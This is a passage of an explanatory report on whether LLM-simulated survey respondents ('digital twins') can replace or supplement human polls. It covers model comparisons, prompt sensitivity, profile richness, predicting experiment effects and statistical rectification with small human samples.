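Small samples probably inflated some of these figures, because chance can make the wrong group rank highest when several are nearly tied, and it widens the gap between the highest and lowest groups. Choosing the wrong group also matters little if the groups hardly differ. A more serious error is that in 28% of the international comparisons, Sonnet's answers showed a gap of at least 25 points where the real gap was 10 points or less. A company relying on those answers could design separate products or messages for two groups that want nearly the same thing.

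A similar mistake could affect tests for discrimination. *Plausible but Not Valid* discusses using synthetic respondents to check whether another automated system treats groups fairly. Since demographic groups of synthetic respondents differ in ways that real groups may not, a biased system could pass the test.

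## Whether a newer model, another prompt or more data helps

A company that sells digital twins could accept all of Pew's measurements but argue that Pew used the wrong model, the wrong prompt or too little information about each person. Pew allows that AI may in time imitate people's answers more accurately. Researchers have tried changing all three. Newer models and different prompts have brought small or inconsistent gains, while detailed information about people has helped a good deal on related questions.

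### Switching to another model

Smith and colleagues devote a chapter of their report to how synthetic results change with the AI model. Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), political scientists at the University of Houston and Ohio State University, compared about 30 models in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* They had the models answer 30 policy questions in place of people who took the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey with more than 17,000 respondents. They chose 2021 because they were reasonably sure that every model's training data reached that far and so included the relevant news.

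They scored each model against a simple program that always gives the majority's answer:

proportionate reduction in error = (E₁ − E₂) / E₁,

where E₁ is the number of individual answers the simple program gets wrong and E₂ is the number the model gets wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, did best, with 72% of answers correct and a reduction of 0.35. Those figures imply that the simple program was right about 57% of the time, so the profiles were worth about 15 points.

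Newer models were not reliably better at estimating totals. The table compares two pairs of models from the same companies. The party columns show the median error across the 30 questions, in percentage points.

| Model | Average error, everyone | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.2 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 29.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 14.0 | 10.9 | 20.7 | 19.0 |
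| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.2 | 11.8 | 15.2 | 24.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.0 | 20.0 | 13.6 | 33.3 |

GPT-5 mini was 10 points more accurate than GPT-3.5 Turbo for Republicans but almost 10 points less accurate for independents. Every other model in the comparison had its largest median error for Republicans, so Pew's trouble with that group is not unique to Claude Opus 4.6. The paper is a working draft from January 2026. The models in its table are cheap versions built for speed, so larger ones might do better.

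Some models were much more accurate when they reported high confidence. A medium-sized version of Google's Gemma 3 got 69% of all answers right, but 83% of the third in which it reported the most confidence. A pollster can't get a more accurate overall result by keeping only those answers, because the public also includes people whose opinions are hard to predict.

Changing the model can also change which groups are misrepresented. Ratto found that different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question. A company that had measured one model's errors for Black adults, for example, would have to measure them again after an upgrade.

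Researchers have since tested models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. Verasight used GPT-6 Sol for its Senate forecasts, which were less accurate than the polling averages. A closer parallel to Pew's twins comes from the Stanford team that interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each. Its paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024, since revised), used Claude Opus 5.5 to answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey for 1,052 people.

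With only demographic profiles, Opus 5.5 matched 60.4% of people's answers. Giving everyone the sample's most common answer would have matched 59.3%. With these profiles, Opus 5.5 was also worse than the much older GPT-4o at reproducing the spread of human answers. Its answers had only 70% of that spread, while GPT-4o's had nearly all of it.

Models have improved a lot at mathematics and programming but little at simulating individual survey respondents. Mathematics and programming tasks have correct answers, whereas a twin has to reproduce a particular person's opinions, doubts and mistakes. A demographic profile may not contain enough information to infer these.

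### The same facts in a different order

A prompt can list a person's age before or after their party. The order carries no information about the person, so it should not affect the result. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 200 survey respondents. They put the demographic and ideological facts into 100 random orders without changing the wording, and for each order calculated the share of simulated respondents who supported each policy.

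| Policy | Average support | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow abortion only for rape, incest or danger to the mother's life | 31% | 21% | 41% |
| Decrease police spending | 45% | 36% | 52% |
| Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 52% | 44% | 58% |
| Increase border patrols | 35% | 32% | 38% |

On 13 of the 30 questions, the highest and lowest results were at least 10 points apart. For police spending and the trade agreement, one order produced majority support and another majority opposition.

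However, these are the most extreme results of 100 attempts, and some of the variation would probably have occurred without any reordering, because an LLM's answers are partly random. On the abortion question, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, was 4.0 points. If 200 simulated respondents answer independently, random draws can produce a standard deviation of at most

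√(0.306 × 0.694 / 200),

or 3.3 points. Order must therefore have contributed something, at least √(4.0² − 3.3²), or about 2.3 points. On police spending the standard deviation was 3.4 points and chance could produce up to 3.5, so the figures don't rule out chance as the whole explanation. Repeating one fixed order 100 times would show how much of the variation is random.

An effect of two or three points still matters to a pollster, and adding more simulated respondents would not remove it if every prompt used the same order. Giving each simulated respondent a different order would help average it out, making the result more stable but not necessarily closer to what people think.

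GPT-3.5 Turbo dates from 2023, and newer models may be less sensitive to wording. Park and colleagues tried several prompts with Claude Opus 5.5 on 64 participants and found no difference in accuracy. That is encouraging, but a small test of individual accuracy could easily miss a shift of a few points in the total. The older warnings about wording in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data* also came from GPT-3.5. Somebody should repeat both GPT-3.5 tests on a current model, which would cost little.

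### Black Republicans

Some supporters of synthetic surveys hope they will be most useful for groups that pollsters struggle to reach. Shor and colleagues tested this with GPT-3.5 Turbo by dividing respondents by race and party.

| Group | People | Average error | Questions with the correct majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| White Democrats | 4,652 | 16.5 points | 90% |
| Black Democrats | 1,682 | 20.8 points | 90% |
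| White Republicans | 4,156 | 29.0 points | 83% |
| Black Republicans | 121 | 26.9 points | 50% |

They conclude that accuracy falls substantially for rare groups. The table supports this only in part. The average error for Black Republicans was very large, but slightly smaller than for White Republicans. The model's ability to identify the majority side did fall sharply. For Black Republicans, it was right on only half of the questions, no better than chance.

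A likely reason is that White Republicans more often take the positions people associate with their party. A model can badly exaggerate those positions and still predict the majority view correctly. For Black Republicans, the same stereotype will often lead the model to predict the wrong majority view.

### Reasoning, voting records and an opinion on tariffs

In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) report Verasight's second experiment, which tested whether a longer prompt would make the method work. They started with the best model from the company's first test and the same 1,500 people. They first added step-by-step reasoning and voting records, then switched to GPT-5, and finally added each person's opinion of Trump's tariffs.

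The researchers compared four versions on three questions: approval of Trump, vote for Congress, and whether to deport most undocumented immigrants or give them a path to legal status. A different version was the most accurate on each question. GPT-5 with all the extra information came within 1 point on the vote for Congress but was the least accurate version on Trump's approval, where the original prompt and model did best.

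Even with everything added, GPT-5's estimate on immigration was off by 11.3 points. The question had only two answers, so the estimated gap between them was off by about 23 points. Immigration is one of the most familiar subjects in American politics, but the model could not estimate opinion on it accurately from people's party, ideology, voting record and view of tariffs.

The extra opinions did make individual answers more accurate. But greater individual accuracy can make the overall result worse if the new information corrects more mistakes in one direction than the other. Suppose that in a survey of 1,000 people, the twins answer "no" for 100 people who said yes and "yes" for 100 people who said no. These mistakes cancel out, so the overall result is right. If adding a fact to every profile corrects 80 of the wrong "no" answers but only 20 of the wrong "yes" answers, the number of mistakes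 falls from 200 to 100, but the share of twins answering "yes" is now 6 percentage points too high.

Morris and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with people who were undecided. They also note that a pollster could choose the version that best matched a recent election and then find it was worse at everything else. Their experiment can't show which additions helped, because the instruction to reason and the voting records were added at the same time. It also had only three questions, all about politics. In the later THESEUS experiment, Morris and colleagues found that newer models and combinations of several models did not help either.

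### Five hundred answers from each person

Pew's and Verasight's profiles were short compared with those in Twin-2K-500, a dataset collected by researchers at Columbia University. It covers 2,058 Americans who answered 500 questions in four waves, which took them 145 minutes on average. More than half of the questions came from personality tests. The rest covered demographics, reasoning ability, attitudes to money and risk, common errors of judgment and how much people would pay for products. One person's answers run to about 128,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel.

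In the first results, twins built from these answers were 72% accurate on questions the researchers had held back, or 88% of the accuracy with which people reproduced their own earlier answers. But many of the test questions came from well-known studies that could have been in the model's training data, and the researchers had not checked how accurate a twin would be with demographics alone.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, made the test harder. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies on subjects from political donations to luxury goods, and 1,784 of them took part in at least one. They registered the studies and 164 outcomes in advance, so they could not report only the ones that turned out well. Each person's twin, running on GPT-4.1, answered the same questions.

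They measured individual accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale).

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. Even poor answers get respectable scores on this measure, so the comparison with simpler methods matters more than the score itself.

| Method | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
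|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Model with no information about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The 486 additional answers raised accuracy by 0.002, which could easily be chance. They improved the correlation to 0.20, but that is still weak, about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 that the researchers had trained further on the dataset were no better overall than the original GPT-4.1. Always taking GPT-4.1's most likely answer gave the best correlation, 0.23. A summary a tenth as long as the full profile worked about as well, which suggests that the profile's length was not what limited the twins' performance.

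To find the source of the difficulty, Peng and colleagues gave the same profiles to XGBoost, a standard machine-learning program, and trained it on other people's answers to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in the profiles, since personality and reasoning tests are of little help in predicting whether someone wants a digital certificate with a luxury handbag.

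In that comparison, the twins ranked people about as well as an XGBoost model trained on data from 180 participants, even though the twins had seen no answers to the new questions. This strength of LLMs might be useful to a researcher who only wants a rough idea of who is likelier to favor something.

### Why a weak correlation does not settle the total

The correlation of 0.20 describes how well the twins told people apart. It does not say how close their average was to the real one. In this invented example, four people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two different models make twins of them:

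| Person | Own answer | Twin from model A | Twin from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Carla | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Dev | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| Average | 3.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 |

Model A puts the four people in exactly the right order, so its correlation is 1, but its average is 2 points too high. Model B's correlation is 0 and its average is perfect. The reason lies in the formula,

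r = Σ(tᵢ − t̄)(hᵢ − h̄) / √(Σ(tᵢ − t̄)² × Σ(hᵢ − h̄)²),

where tᵢ is a twin's answer, hᵢ is the person's answer, and t̄ and h̄ are the averages. The calculation subtracts the averages before it compares anything, so an error that is the same for everyone disappears.

A pollster who needs only a topline would prefer model B, while a company that wants to know which customers to call first would prefer model A. Someone who wants to compare groups needs some of each model's strengths.

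The Columbia twins also did poorly on group averages. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, which would be nearly 18 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The researchers estimate that asking about ten people would give an equally accurate average.

Correlations also depend on how they are calculated. Peng and colleagues compared different people's answers to the same question. The first version of the Stanford interview study compared one person's answers to different questions and found much higher correlations. That test is easier because almost everybody agrees more with some statements than with others. A twin given no information about the person could still predict more agreement with "children deserve a safe home" than with "taxes should double".

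### Five ways the Columbia twins differed from people

The twins in the Columbia studies lacked variety, as Pew's did. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. They were closer to the answers the model gave with no profile than to those of the people they were meant to copy. The researchers call this insufficient individuation, meaning that 500 answers had not moved the twins far enough from the model's standard reply.

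When the profile did change a twin's answers, demographics accounted for much of the change. On a scale where 1 is the full range of possible answers, the full twins' answers differed by 0.13 from those of twins made with demographics alone and by 0.25 from those of the real people. The researchers interpret this as stereotyping. It may also partly reflect how little the personality and reasoning tests helped predict answers to the new questions, since a sensible forecaster without better information would rely on demographics too.

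Accuracy was higher for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. This resembles Ratto's results for disadvantaged groups, but here the model had hundreds of answers from each person, so even a long profile does not guarantee that a model will describe everyone equally well.

The twins' answers were also more favorable than people's toward trusting others, paying taxes for healthcare and using algorithms in hiring. They described targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on privacy than people did, so a technology company that used twins to find out whether customers minded it would get too favorable an answer.

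The researchers call the last distortion hyper-rationality. The twins' answers showed more knowledge and fewer mistakes than people's answers did. In one study, they showed far more knowledge of fees and surcharges than the answers of their human counterparts.

People often stick with an option that has already been selected for them, which psychologists call a default effect. In the Columbia studies, participants showed this effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation. Their twins showed it for organ donation but not for green energy. A famous 2003 study had found a strong default effect in organ donation, and the twins reproduced that published result instead of the participants' own choices.

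Similarly, earlier research had reported that a method for discouraging people from sharing false news worked, but in the new study it worked on the twins and not on the people. A researcher who used twins to check whether an old finding still held could get a false confirmation.

### How consistent people are with themselves

When the Stanford participants answered the General Social Survey questions again two weeks later, they gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. The Columbia figures imply a consistency of about 82% on the distance-based measure.

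A person's own consistency makes a twin's score easier to judge, but it is not a strict upper limit. Both of a person's answers contain some random variation, while a twin could always give the answer that person usually gives. If a person gives their usual answer to a yes-or-no question with probability q, the chance that two separate answers agree is

q² + (1 − q)².

If a person gives their usual answer 89% of the time, their answers on two occasions will match about 80% of the time. A twin that always gave the usual answer would be right 89% of the time, so it would predict the person better than the person's own earlier answer did. If people with the same 80% consistency are completely firm on some questions and guess on others, the best possible score can be as low as 80%. So a twin that reaches 90% of a person's own consistency may have more room for improvement than the remaining 10%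 suggests.

### Richer profiles with a newer model

The most favorable evidence for digital twins comes from the revised Stanford study, which combined Claude Opus 5.5 with much better information about each person. These are its results on the General Social Survey:

| Information in the profile | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
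| Two-hour interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

The fullest profile closed almost two-thirds of the gap between a demographic twin's accuracy and the person's own consistency. The twins were not just copying answers, because Park and colleagues removed the test questions from the profiles and dropped 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview.

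Fuller profiles also made the twins more like individuals. With demographics alone, the twins agreed with the model's generic answer 75% of the time and with the person they represented 61%. With the fullest profile, they agreed with the generic answer 64% of the time and with the person 73%, which reverses the pattern in the Columbia studies. The accuracy gap between political groups shrank from 7.9 to 5.2 points, the same as the gap in how consistently people in those groups answered the questions.

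Overall results improved by about half:

| Measure | Demographics | Fullest profile | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Spread of answers relative to people | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

These gains are large and bear directly on Pew's complaints about exaggerated differences and missing disagreement. The remaining errors are big for a poll. An error of 0.16 standard deviations is 8 percentage points on an evenly divided yes-or-no question, or roughly the error of a poll of about 40 people, by the rough method the Columbia researchers used. The twins also still tied people's attitudes too closely to their ideology.

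The participants had played games in which they could keep money or share it. The fullest profiles predicted their choices no better than demographics did, and predicting the average choice for everyone worked about as well.

The newer model seems to account for only part of the twins' accuracy. Interview twins matched 69.4% of people's answers, or about 87% of the rate at which people matched their own. The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported 85% on a slightly larger set of questions. But Opus 5.5 made better use of the fullest profiles in a comparison of overall averages, so a newer model and richer data may each increase the other's benefit.

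Three of the researchers founded the simulation startup Simile, and a fourth owns shares in it. The team designed the study and collected the data before the company existed, but revised the paper afterward. They published their code and overall results, and they report failures as well as gains.

The contrast with Columbia is probably due to what the profiles covered. The Stanford profiles contained answers to other questions from the same social survey and a long conversation about people's lives and views. The interviews contained direct answers to about one in ten test questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. Columbia's personality and reasoning tests were much less related to the new questions. Cutting 80% of the interview text at random lowered the match only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which also suggests that relevance matters more than length.

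### The test that is still missing

Relevant data is expensive. Park and colleagues paid each person $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. At that rate, data for 3,000 twins would cost $180,000 in payments to participants alone, a little more than Pew pays its panel members for three surveys the size of its February survey.

The information also gets old. In the Stanford study, people were interviewed and tested in the same summer, so the profiles were current. A buyer would want to use a 2024 interview to estimate opinion in 2026, after an election and two years of news. Some of what people said about their childhoods would still be useful, but their views of the economy or the president might not be. A repeat survey of the same 1,052 people would show how fast the twins lose accuracy.

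The General Social Survey has asked many of its questions for decades, and the researchers did not test whether a detailed profile helps predict answers about events after the model's training cutoff. It might, because someone's long account of why they distrust the government could be a good clue to their view of a new surveillance law, though not to whether they had heard of it.

Pew is well placed to test whether more data and a newer model help, because many members of its panel have answered dozens of surveys. It could build twins from those members' past opinions instead of from background facts alone, run them on a newer model and ask about the events of that month. If the twins' answers came within two or three points of the members' own, both overall and for Republicans and Black adults, the case against synthetic surveys would be much weaker.

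## Where simulated answers are useful, and what pollsters allow

LLMs have been poor at estimating how many people hold an opinion, but they are often better at predicting how much a message will change it.

### Predicting the results of experiments

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly divide people into groups, show the groups different texts and ask everyone the same questions. One group might read an argument for a new vaccine while another reads nothing about it. The difference between the groups' average answers is the treatment effect.

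*Large language models can predict results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar et al., *Nature*, July 2026) covers 70 such experiments from the United States, with 119,330 participants and 469 treatment effects. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, answer as representative samples of Americans who had read each text, then compared the simulated answers between groups, as they would with people.

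The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 across 476 effects in *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. People's pooled forecasts were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Memorization cannot explain the correlation, because it stayed high for experiments that nobody had published or posted before the model's training cutoff.

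Each data point in the Nature study is an average over many people, which cancels out most of what is peculiar to individuals. The study's figure of 0.85 is far higher than the Columbia twins' 0.20, but it therefore doesn't measure how well the model tells individuals apart.

Effects can also be easier to predict than levels of opinion because the subtraction removes some of the model's bias. If h₁ is the share of people who favor something after reading a message, h₀ is the share among people who did not read it, and b₁ and b₀ are the model's errors for the two groups, then

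simulated effect = (h₁ + b₁) − (h₀ + b₀) = (h₁ − h₀) + (b₁ − b₀).

When the two errors are equal, they disappear. Even when they are not, the model may still rank messages correctly, as in this invented example:

| Share in favor | People | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Read no argument | 40% | 55% |
| Read an argument about cost | 42% | 59% |
| Read an argument about safety | 46% | 67% |

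The simulated levels are 15 to 21 points too high, an error that would make them useless in a poll. But in both columns, the safety argument has three times the effect of the cost argument.

Another likely reason is that the prompt contains more of the information the model needs. An LLM can compare two arguments from their text, but to estimate how many Americans already favor a vaccine, it needs facts about the country that may be missing from both the prompt and its training text.

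Simulated effects can also correlate perfectly with real ones and still be too large. In the example, the simulated effects are 4 and 12 points and the real ones are 2 and 6, but the correlation is perfect because doubling every number does not change it. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 overestimated effects, and the economist Steve Bickley, who was not involved in the study, says it did so by a factor of about two. A health agency that needs a gain of 5 points to justify a campaign might therefore approve one with a predicted gain of 8, although the real gain would probably be closer to 4. The agency could halve every prediction, but it would need human results to know whether halving was right for its own subject.

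The correlation was lower in a second collection of 15 megastudies, large experiments that test many treatments at once, though GPT-4 still did about as well as pooled expert forecasts. The drop may be partly because the treatments were more alike. In a mixed collection of experiments, a model can raise its correlation by predicting larger effects on subjects where opinion moves easily and smaller ones where it hardly moves. That doesn't help a campaign choose among twenty messages about one subject, so 0.85 is probably too optimistic for that task.

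Predicting who will respond to a message is harder still. *The AI interviewer* cites a study in which Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which an effect depends on something else, as when a message persuades young people but not older people. To get an interaction right, the model's errors have to cancel within each group, and the exaggerated group differences in Pew's test are a reason to doubt that they will.

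According to Bickley, Ashokkumar and colleagues found fairly good accuracy across demographic groups, with somewhat better results for white and Republican samples. This can be consistent with Pew's finding that its twins did especially badly for Republicans. A model can be 15 points wrong about how many Republicans support a policy and still predict how much a message will change that support, as long as its error is about the same before and after the message.

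Simulated answers are most useful for deciding what to test on people. A campaign with twenty draft messages and enough money to test five could have an LLM and several staff members rank the drafts, then test the top five in a real experiment. In the study, combining the model's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. Averaging two forecasts reduces the typical error by about 30% if their errors are independent and of the same typical size.

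People with bad intentions can also use AI models to rank messages. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify the social media posts most likely to reduce people's willingness to get a COVID vaccine. A company can train its model to refuse to write such posts, but Bickley points out that the model may still help someone choose the most harmful ones from an existing set.

### Trying out a questionnaire

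*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) argues that researchers who focus on replacing human participants overlook other uses of LLMs. One of these uses comes before anyone has answered a question.

Long questionnaires contain rules about who gets which question. Pollsters might ask only parents about schools, and only parents of teenagers about exams. One wrong rule can send people without children to the exam questions or skip half the parents. Twenty yes-or-no questions have more than a million possible combinations of answers, too many to check by hand.

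An LLM can fill in a draft questionnaire hundreds of times under different profiles. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026) says this can reveal broken rules, unclear wording, unexpected routes through the questions and excessive length. A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the main professional body for US pollsters, wrote the report. The task force included researchers from Pew, Gallup, the Census Bureau and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago.

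Simulated answers can help test a questionnaire even if they don't resemble the public's. If a 40-year-old mother of two ends up at a question about retirement homes, the researcher can find the mistake in the rules that decide which question comes next, whether or not real mothers would have given the same answers. A false alarm takes a few minutes to rule out. A simple program that picks answers at random can also find broken rules, but it can't provide feedback on the wording.

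The method is less reliable for testing question wording. Pollsters usually do this by asking a few people to explain what they thought a question meant. An LLM may easily interpret a sentence that confuses many people, because it was trained on far more text than they have read. Rothschild and colleagues also warn that teams relying too heavily on simulated respondents may adapt their questions to the model's assumptions instead of the public's understanding.

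In *LLMs Do Not Respond like Survey Respondents*, NORC researchers Huang, Sepulvado and colleagues (2024) looked into whether LLMs could speed up the design of open-ended questions, which people answer in their own words. People's answers to such questions tend to be short and alike. The title gives the general result, which is still useful as a caution, because a draft question that gets a thoughtful paragraph from an LLM may get only a few words from a person.

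In a more recent study, Rotem Monsa and colleagues at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem went beyond checking for mistakes and had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, as the Taiwanese outlet 台灣產經新聞網 reports in *研究發現 ChatGPT 能在受試者參加前 預測人格測試結果* (2026). GPT-4 based one on the descriptions of personality disorders in the DSM-5, a standard psychiatric manual, and the other on astrology books. It also predicted the average answer to each question and the correlations between questions. The researchers then gave both questionnaires to 600 adults, and the predictions were close.

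Such correlations matter to people who design questionnaires. If five questions are meant to measure distrust, people who agree with one should tend to agree with the others. The questions from the psychiatric manual formed groups almost as consistent as those in an established personality test. The traits that astrologers assign to the same sign or element did not correlate in real people. A researcher who could predict these patterns could drop weak questions before paying for a pilot survey.

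GPT-4's success in predicting average answers here is consistent with its failures in opinion polls. People have written about trust, anxiety and shyness for centuries, and the average person's personality changes little from one month to the next. GPT-4 also wrote the questions, so it may have chosen wording that made the answers easy to predict. The researchers caution that results may differ in other languages and in non-Western cultures. Plausible questions are not evidence that a test is sound, because GPT-4 could invent personality traits from a Bosch oven manual, according to TechRadar's *GPT-4 guessed how 600 people would answer personality questions* (2026).

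### Correcting synthetic answers with human ones

A pollster who wants to know how common an opinion is can combine synthetic answers with a small survey of people. A method called rectification uses the human answers to estimate the model's error and remove it.

In an invented example, a pollster has the profiles of 10,000 people and interviews another 500 chosen at random from the same population. An LLM answers for all 10,500. Among the 10,000 twins, 56% favor a proposal. Among the 500 people in the interviews, 48% favor it, compared with 57% of their twins. The twins are therefore 9 points too favorable where the pollster can check them, and subtracting 9 from 56 gives a rectified estimate of 47%. In general,

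rectified estimate = (1/N) Σ tᵢ + (1/n) Σ (hⱼ − tⱼ),

where the first sum covers the N twins of people the pollster did not interview, and the second covers the n people who gave both a human answer hⱼ and a synthetic answer tⱼ.

This correction removes the model's bias, however large. If every group of twins had been 20 points more favorable, the measured gap would also have grown by 20 points, and the estimate would still be 47%. The correction does not remove bias in the human sample.

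The same calculation in another order shows how little the twins contribute:

48 + (56 − 57) = 47.

The estimate starts from the human result and moves down by one point, because the 500 people's twins gave slightly more favorable answers than everyone else's twins. This adjustment corrects for chance differences between the people interviewed and everyone else. It works only to the extent that the twins distinguish supporters from opponents, so their correlation with individual answers matters here.

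Weakly correlated twins can even make the estimate worse, because comparing two sets of twins adds noise of its own. The pollster can limit this by multiplying every synthetic answer by a number λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the estimate is just the human result, and at λ = 1 it is the full correction above. With an unlimited number of twins, the variance of the estimate is

[Var(h) − 2λ Cov(h, t) + λ² Var(t)] / n.

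Cov(h, t), the covariance, measures how far the human and synthetic answers rise and fall together. The variance is smallest when λ = Cov(h, t) / Var(t), where it equals

Var(h) × (1 − r²) / n,

with r the correlation between people's answers and their twins'. An ordinary random sample has a variance of Var(h) / n, so with the best choice of λ, n interviews are worth

n / (1 − r²)

ordinary ones. The next table applies this to 1,000 interviews. The last column shows what happens if the pollster uses the full correction, assuming that the twins' answers vary as much as people's.

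| Correlation | Worth of 1,000 interviews with the best λ | Worth with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1,042 | 625 |
| 0.50 | 1,333 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 2,778 | 2,500 |
| 0.90 | 5,263 | 5,000 |

At the Columbia twins' correlation of 0.20, an unlimited supply of synthetic answers adds the equivalent of 42 interviews to a survey of 1,000. If an interview costs $20, that saves about $840, before the cost of collecting the profiles and running the model. The German twins' correlation of 0.59 would make 1,000 interviews equivalent to about 1,530. A pollster would need a correlation of about 0.9 to replace four out of five interviews.

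The Nature study's 0.85 has no place in this formula, which needs a correlation between individual people and their twins.

The table also compares rectification with an unweighted sample, but real pollsters weight theirs. If the twins' profiles contain only age, race, education and party, and the pollster already weights by those traits, weighting will have corrected most of the chance sampling error that rectification would correct. To improve the estimate much further, the twins would need information that the weights leave out, such as long interviews or answers to related questions.

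### How to spend the human answers

A pollster with some human answers could also use them for fine-tuning, which means training the model further to make its answers more accurate in the first place. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2026) compared these uses on a large US survey of what people eat and two questions from Pew's American Trends Panel. One question was about people's standard of living compared with their parents', and the other was about whether Supreme Court justices keep their own politics out of their decisions.

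The researchers generated answers in four ways, using GPT-4o mini and three small open models. One method used prompts with demographics alone, and another used prompts with a written portrait based on the person's past answers. The other two used fine-tuning on earlier survey data. Without rectification, the methods' average errors ranged from 35% to 86% of the true value. With 100 human answers and a well-chosen λ, all the average errors fell below 5.5%.

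This is mostly due to the 100 people. A random sample of 100 gives an unbiased estimate without an LLM, and the best values of λ were low, averaging about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The rectified estimate for the court was therefore almost entirely the human one. The synthetic answers added precision. In the best case, 100 interviews gave the precision of 114, and the four methods' average gains in effective sample size were between 1% and 7%. With λ fixed at 1, the effective size of the human sample fell by between 32% and 43% on average, as the formula predicts for a correlation near 0.2.

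Slides from the National Academies give a similar gain, about 15%, from adding 10,000 synthetic answers to 100 human ones. They show that the gain is so small because women of the same age, weight and ethnicity, none of them on a special diet, can eat very different amounts, and the model cannot predict which of them eats more.

Krsteski and colleagues then divided 1,000 human answers about diet between fine-tuning and rectification. No answer could serve both purposes, because a model usually makes smaller errors on answers it has trained on, which would make the measured gap too small. The error was lowest when 20% of the answers went to fine-tuning and 80% to rectification. When fine-tuning took 60% or more, the average error rose from about 1.2% to 3.0% of the true value, while the efficiency gain rose only from 0.3% to 1.2%. The researchers conclude that using every human answer for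 fine-tuning, as is common, is a poor choice for this purpose.

A pollster should also compare these options with simply reporting what the 1,000 people said. If m of n human answers go to fine-tuning, the remaining ones are worth (n − m) / (1 − r²) interviews, which exceeds n only if

r² > m / n.

Using 200 of 1,000 answers for fine-tuning is therefore worthwhile only if the resulting correlation is above 0.45. The small gains on diet suggest that the models fell far short of that. Fine-tuning makes more sense when the training answers come from old surveys that are already paid for, or when the same model will answer many other questions.

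Correcting the total can also make a group's figure worse. Suppose the twins' figures are 20 points too high for men and 2 points too low for women, for an average error of 9 points. Subtracting 9 points from both figures leaves men 11 points too high and women 11 points too low. Something like this happened with diet, where rectification reduced the error for men from 13.9% to 8.7% but increased it for women from 4.6% to 7.3%. The error fell in the other five groups that Krsteski and colleagues list. To correct a group's figure properly, a pollster needs enough human answers from that group, so rectification does not remove the cost of surveying hard-to-reach people.

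Researchers can apply the same idea to experiments. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, call simulated participants unreliable substitutes for human ones and study how a model's predictions can make a human experiment more precise. Their software helps researchers divide a budget between recruiting people and generating predictions. When the predictions are weak, nearly all of the money should go to recruiting people.

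### Whether a forecast of opinion is a poll

Some pollsters object to synthetic surveys, however accurate, because polling means asking people what they think. To them, a figure that nobody's answers went into is a forecast of opinion. Rothschild and colleagues raise this objection before they discuss any technical problem, writing that a generated response is "a model-based approximation of what a person might say".

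If digital twins had matched every good poll for ten years, a newspaper might use them to report that 60% of Americans support a new law. The figure could well be correct, but no American would have been asked about the law or had the chance to say something unexpected. A government that ignored the figure would be ignoring a prediction rather than people who took the trouble to answer a poll. *What is "Synthetic Sample"*, by the polling company Verian, makes a similar point about legitimacy and considers human answers especially important when research informs public policy or democratic decisions. Verian makes its money from surveys of people, but the argument does not depend on who makes it.

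The obvious reply is that pollsters already estimate the opinions of people they have not asked. The 5,119 people in Pew's February survey stood for more than 250 million adults, or about 50,000 each. Weighting also depends on an assumption that Eckman (2025), a survey methodologist, writes for opt-in samples as

E(Y | X, R) = E(Y | X),

where Y is the opinion, X stands for the characteristics used in weighting and R for whether a person took part. In words, people with the same characteristics hold the same opinions on average whether or not they joined the survey. The pollster can't confirm this by looking at the survey, because the people who stayed out of it gave no answers.

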